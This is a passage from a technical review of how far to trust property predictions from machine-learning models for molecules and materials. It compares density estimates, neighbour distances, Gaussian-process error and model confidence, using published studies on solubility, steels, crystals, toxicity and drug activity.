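Unusual molecules were nearly three times as likely as others to be bad cases, so the assumption is partly true. But rejecting every unusual molecule would exclude 42% of the data, and about two thirds of those rejections would be unnecessary. It would also miss a third of the bad cases. The criterion of two detectors out of 18 is lenient, and a stricter one would reject fewer molecules but miss more bad cases.

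Many of the 1,353 ordinary molecules with bad predictions were very similar to molecules with very different solubilities. Panapitiya and Saldanha suspect that the features represent isomers poorly, and also mention noise and errors in the recorded values. These problems are all consistent with the failures described above, and a score that uses only the features cannot detect any of these problems.

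### Can anyone prove it?

Baskin and colleagues argued that one can prove that accuracy is higher inside the dense region than outside it. The examples above show that this isn't true for every property and every model, so a proof has to assume something about the property, the noise and the model.

The inequality for the nearest-neighbour predictor is one result of this kind. It requires the same L and noise everywhere, and it gives only an upper bound on the error. A smaller bound in the dense region does not guarantee a smaller error there, since the property might be constant in the sparse region.

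Averaging over many possible properties gives a stronger result. Suppose the property is a random smooth function with variance 1, in which the values at two inputs a distance D apart have correlation exp(−D²/2w²). The width w sets how far one value is informative about another. This is the assumption behind a Gaussian process model. With exact measurements, the best prediction at q has an expected squared error of

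1 − cᵀC⁻¹c,

where c lists the correlations between the query and the training inputs and C is the table of correlations among the training inputs. The measured values do not appear in the formula, so under this assumption the inputs alone do determine how far to trust a prediction. Adding a training point never increases the expected error.

Even here, density is only a proxy for the right quantity. The table compares the two for the five-point example, using the same width for the KDE and for the smoothness of the property.

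| Query | Density, width 1 | Expected squared error, width 1 | Density, width 3 | Expected squared error, width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.193 | 0.01 | 0.101 | below 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.0018 | 1.00 | 0.053 | 0.06 |
| 10.5 | 0.070 | 0.22 | 0.031 | 0.02 |

At width 1 the two scores rank the queries in the same order. At width 3 the density ranks 7 as safer than 10.5, although the expected error at 7 is three times as large. The density adds up the contributions of all five training points, whereas the expected error at 10.5 is low mainly because one exact measurement lies half a unit away. So a proof of Baskin and colleagues' claim would need a property that is equally smooth and measured with equal noise everywhere, a model suited to that smoothness, and a density estimate that ranks queries in the same order as the expected error. Experiments would have to show whether real data come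 close enough to these conditions.

### A test on materials data

Schultz and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of a KDE for this purpose. Their dissimilarity score is

d(q) = 1 − f(q)/max f(xᵢ),

where f is the density estimate and the maximum is over the training points. It is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where the estimated density is zero.

Four of their five data sets came from materials science: the energy barrier for an impurity atom moving through a metal, the yield strength of steels, the change in the temperature at which irradiated steel becomes brittle, and the critical temperature of superconductors. The fifth was synthetic, generated from the Friedman function. They fitted a random forest and three ensembles, one each of neural networks, support vector regressions and ordinary linear regressions, to every data set, giving 20 combinations of model and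 data. They calibrated the spread of predictions within each ensemble and used it as the error bar.

Schultz and colleagues used ordinary five-fold splits, but random splits alone would have produced few unfamiliar queries. They therefore also grouped the data into two or three clusters in feature space and left out one cluster at a time. They resampled the points within each cluster to create many versions of this test. The pooled test data ranged from queries much like the training data to queries from a region with no training data.

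They used four definitions of "out of domain":

- The material belongs to a chemical group that an expert considers unrelated to the training data.
- The error of a single prediction exceeds the average error from always guessing the mean.
- The RMSE of a group of predictions with similar scores exceeds the standard deviation of the training values.
- The error bars of such a group are less accurate than those of a crude model that always predicts the mean and gives the overall standard deviation as its uncertainty.

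The last definition uses the ratio of each error to its predicted uncertainty. It measures the area between the cumulative distribution of these ratios and that of a standard normal distribution. The area is small when the predicted uncertainties are accurate.

By the chemical definition, the best F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 over six tests. The tests used equal numbers of related and unrelated materials, so accepting everything would have given an F1 of 0.67. The near-perfect results included separating steels from copper and aluminium alloys, which is not hard. The impurity data were a more demanding test, and the score placed lanthanides closer to the training metals than expected. Reaching 95% precision, so that 95% of accepted materials were related ones, required a cut-off so strict that recall fell to 0.20.

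### What the single errors show

The definition based on single errors tests the assumption most directly. The area under the precision-recall curve exceeded the baseline by 0.08 to 0.48 in all 20 combinations, so the score always carried some information about the errors. The best F1 was above 0.7 in 18 combinations.

That second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because accepting every prediction gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), where b is the share of predictions that are reliable. This exceeds 0.7 whenever b is above 0.54, as it was in 14 of the 20 combinations. The next table shows how much the density cut-off added, with each range covering the four model types.

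| Data set | F1 from accepting everything | Best F1 with the density score | Models whose best cut-off accepted practically everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity barriers | 0.65–0.74 | 0.86–0.93 | 0 of 4 |
| Friedman function | 0.78–0.86 | 0.89–0.95 | 0 of 4 |
| Irradiated steel | 0.77–0.85 | 0.81–0.89 | 2 of 4 |
| Steel strength | 0.62–0.78 | 0.66–0.78 | 2 of 4 |
| Superconductors | 0.60–0.77 | 0.65–0.77 | 3 of 4 |

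The score was very useful for the impurity barriers, which the later test with up to 1,000 features also used. It hardly improved F1 for superconductors, but it still ranked their prediction errors better than chance, so a user who wanted higher precision could choose a stricter cut-off and accept fewer predictions.

It is less clear that the results are due to density itself. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the best cut-off was d = 1.00 to two decimals, which is at or very near zero density. With the Epanechnikov kernel that Schultz and colleagues used, a cut-off at zero density is the same as a nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 and the bandwidth as its cut-off. One training point within that distance is enough, and additional points don't change the decision. One reason they gave for preferring density to distance was that this rule handles isolated training points poorly. Their main table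 doesn't include a neighbour rule, so it can't show whether counting the neighbours works better than only checking that there is one.

The design of the test favours such a cut-off. Leaving out a whole cluster produces many queries with large errors and no training data nearby, and a rule can score well just by separating these from ordinary queries. This is a realistic test of whether a rule can detect queries outside the model's training region, but it provides weaker evidence that errors within that region are smaller where the training data are denser.

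Schultz and colleagues tested stricter error limits on the Friedman data with a random forest. When they lowered the limit to a quarter of its original value, the best cut-off moved to d = 0.74, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.73. At a hundredth of the original value, precision fell to 0.19. No domain score could do well at that limit, because whether an error is tiny or merely small depends largely on chance.

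### Why the grouped results look better

For the definition based on group RMSE, F1 was 1.00 in 16 of the 20 combinations and at least 0.76 in the others. Schultz and colleagues sorted the test predictions by d, divided them into about ten bins and labelled each bin as a whole. Averaging is useful because it removes the effect of chance on single errors, but it also makes the task much easier.

Suppose one bin has an RMSE of 0.9 standard deviations and the next has 1.1. If the limit is 1, a cut-off between them classifies both bins correctly. But if the errors are normally distributed, 27% of those in the accepted bin still exceed the limit, compared with 36% in the rejected bin, so the distinction is of little use to someone with a single query.

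The score under test, d, also determines which predictions are binned together. The cut-off is chosen to maximise F1 on the same few bins that determine the reported F1. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that the perfect scores may partly reflect overfitting, which is why they also report single errors. The grouped results are still good evidence that average error rises as density falls, but not that the rule can separate good predictions from bad ones almost perfectly.

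The results for error bars were mixed, even with grouping. F1 exceeded 0.7 in 11 of the 20 combinations and was perfect in nine of those. The random forests had a perfect score on all five data sets, while the linear ensembles had no perfect scores. On the Friedman data, the linear ensemble's error bars were not acceptable in any density bin. A density score can show where error bars stop being acceptable only if some of the model's error bars are acceptable.

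In another experiment, Schultz and colleagues shuffled the property values among the inputs and refitted a random forest. This left the inputs, and therefore their densities, unchanged, but in every bin the model now did worse than guessing the mean. They reasonably do not count this as a failure of the domain method, because a model with no predictive ability has no domain to find. This also means that a density score is useful only after someone has checked the model's accuracy in the dense region.

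### Extrapolation in name only

Researchers often test how well a model generalizes by withholding a whole category of data from training. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 such tests on three large databases of crystals. Each test withheld a category, such as every material containing a certain element or every crystal with a certain symmetry. Models trained on the remaining data then predicted properties of the withheld materials, chiefly formation energy.

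Most of these tests were easy. When Li and colleagues withheld one element at a time from one database, a graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and a simpler boosted decision tree model did so for 68%. To find out why, they compressed each model's features into a two-dimensional map, estimated the density of the training data there with a Gaussian KDE, and counted a test material as covered if the density at its position was at least 0.001.

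When all materials with five or more elements were withheld from training, 92% of them were still in regions of feature space that the training data covered. Other researchers had presented success on this kind of test as an ability that emerges in large models. When the fifth row of the periodic table was withheld, 93% of the withheld materials were in covered regions. A withheld element can have close chemical relatives in the training data, and a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so materials from a withheld category can still fall in regions the training data covers.

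The hard tests gave different results. When oxygen compounds were withheld from training, 87% of them were outside the covered region. R² was close to zero for those compounds and above 0.9 for the rest. When hydrogen compounds were withheld from another database, the 13% that were covered had an R² of 0.8. In both tests, the density separated good predictions from bad ones within a group of compounds that a chemist might have accepted or rejected as a whole.

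Li and colleagues traced the poor predictions for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen compounds mainly to chemistry rather than crystal structure, and concluded that the relation between composition and energy is drastically different for these elements than for others. As the training set without hydrogen grew from 10,000 to a million materials, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. The graph network systematically overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so it could still rank those compounds by energy. Refusing all predictions outside the dense region would discard that ranking.

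Li and colleagues found large errors more often at low density, and the average error tended to fall as density rose, but many individual materials did not fit this pattern. The two-dimensional map adds some uncertainty, because compressing many features into two can change which regions look dense. For interatomic potentials, the review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a density estimate that chooses the number of neighbours separately for each query, and reports that this estimate also correlates with the potentials' errors.

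### The model's own confidence

A classifier usually estimates a probability for the class it predicts, which can serve as a measure of confidence. *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) compared such confidence measures with novelty measures, which use only the features. The comparison covered ten data sets on properties such as toxicity and drug activity, and six kinds of classifier, from random forests to linear discriminant analysis. The novelty measures were several distances to the five nearest training molecules and the average cosine similarity to those five. All of them reflect how dense the data are around a query, although none was a KDE.

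Every confidence measure had a better average rank over the ten data sets than every novelty measure, for all six classifiers. With random forests, the class probability ordered predictions significantly better than chance on all ten data sets. Cosine similarity, the best novelty measure, did so on five, and the average Euclidean distance to five neighbours did so on four.

For a random forest tested on the Ames data, which record whether chemicals cause mutations in bacteria, novelty measures did little better than assigning trust at random, while the class probability did clearly better. The comparison uses the area under the ROC curve, which here measures how well a score ranks mutagenic molecules above the others, so it depends on both the classifier's decisions and the trust placed in each. Random trust gave 0.80, and perfect knowledge of the errors would have given 0.96. The class probability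 gave 0.87, while two novelty measures, cosine similarity and average distance, gave 0.81 and 0.79.

Klingspohn and colleagues explain this by the position of the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other. An isolated molecule may be far from the boundary on the correct side, where the prediction is safe, while a molecule in a crowded region may be right beside the boundary, where the classes overlap.

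A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two classes are equally common and have a single feature, which is normally distributed with a mean of −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The combined density is highest at x = 0, where it is 0.242, but the best possible classifier is also least reliable there, with an error rate of one half. At x = 3 the density is only 0.027, yet the classifier is wrong for about one query in 400.

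The comparison favours confidence in one respect, because Klingspohn and colleagues mostly split their data at random. The test molecules therefore came from the same distribution as the training molecules, and few were really unfamiliar. They also used many features, 166 structural counts for most data sets, and suggest that this may have weakened the distances. But the result is convincing for ordinary queries, and it fits the reaction data of Rakhimbekova and colleagues, where the highest-ranked rules also used the measured values.

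### Two different jobs

Far from the training data, a confidence measure has no data to support it. In the two-class example, the class probability formula gives a query at x = 30 a chance of error below 10⁻²⁵. That figure assumes that the two normal distributions still hold at x = 30, where there are no examples. If the query belongs to a third kind of molecule, the figure is meaningless, and any reasonable density rule would reject the query.

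On this view, a domain rule determines whether the model's own confidence can be trusted, and that confidence then indicates how far to trust the individual prediction. Hosni and colleagues tested the first part directly. They fitted random forests to structural fingerprints and added calibrated uncertainty estimates. They used conformal prediction intervals for numerical properties and Venn-ABERS, which converts a classifier's scores into probabilities, for classes. Their domain rule calculated the average distance from a query molecule to its three nearest training molecules, and did the same for each training molecule. It rejected the query if its average was more than about 1.64 standard deviations above the training mean.

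The test molecules came from later dates or from separate clusters, as new compounds in a real project often do. For each data set, Hosni and colleagues used five measures of quality to test whether the uncertainty estimates were better inside the domain than outside. The ranges in the table cover the different measures and test sets.

| Data | Cases where estimates were better inside the domain | Cases also significant after correction for multiple tests |
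|---|---|---|
| 12 drug-related classification targets | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| 12 toxicity classification targets | 67–100% | 0% |
| 21 numerical activity data sets | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Persistence in soil, four time periods | 75–100% | 0% |
| Oil–water partition, four time periods | 50–100% | 0–100% |

Results inside and outside the domain usually differed in the expected direction, but often not by enough to rule out chance. This is unsurprising for the toxicity targets, since each test set had only 4 to 20 molecules outside the domain. For the numerical activity data, only interval width gave significant results after correction, with wider intervals outside the domain. That is weak support for the claim, because good intervals should widen for unfamiliar molecules.

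Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is a better test. The target was 68%. In the numerical activity data, average coverage was lower outside the domain than inside in about three quarters of the comparisons, though it fell slightly short of 68% inside too. For oil–water partition, coverage exceeded 68% in two of the four periods inside the domain and in none outside it.

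Refusing to make predictions outside the domain can exclude most new compounds. In the drug-related classification tests, which gave some of the clearest results, between 57% and 96% of the later compounds were outside the domain. Hosni and colleagues suggest treating predictions for such compounds as having maximum uncertainty, which keeps the compounds available for testing without relying on the model's stated confidence in them.

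Their rule used neighbour distance, and a density estimate might do better or worse. A user can test this by holding out the most recent compounds, or whole clusters, and plotting the errors and the coverage of the error bars against the domain score. The same plot for a random split is a useful comparison. If the errors rise with the score only when whole clusters are missing, the score is useful for detecting unfamiliar queries, but the remaining queries should be ranked by the model's own confidence.
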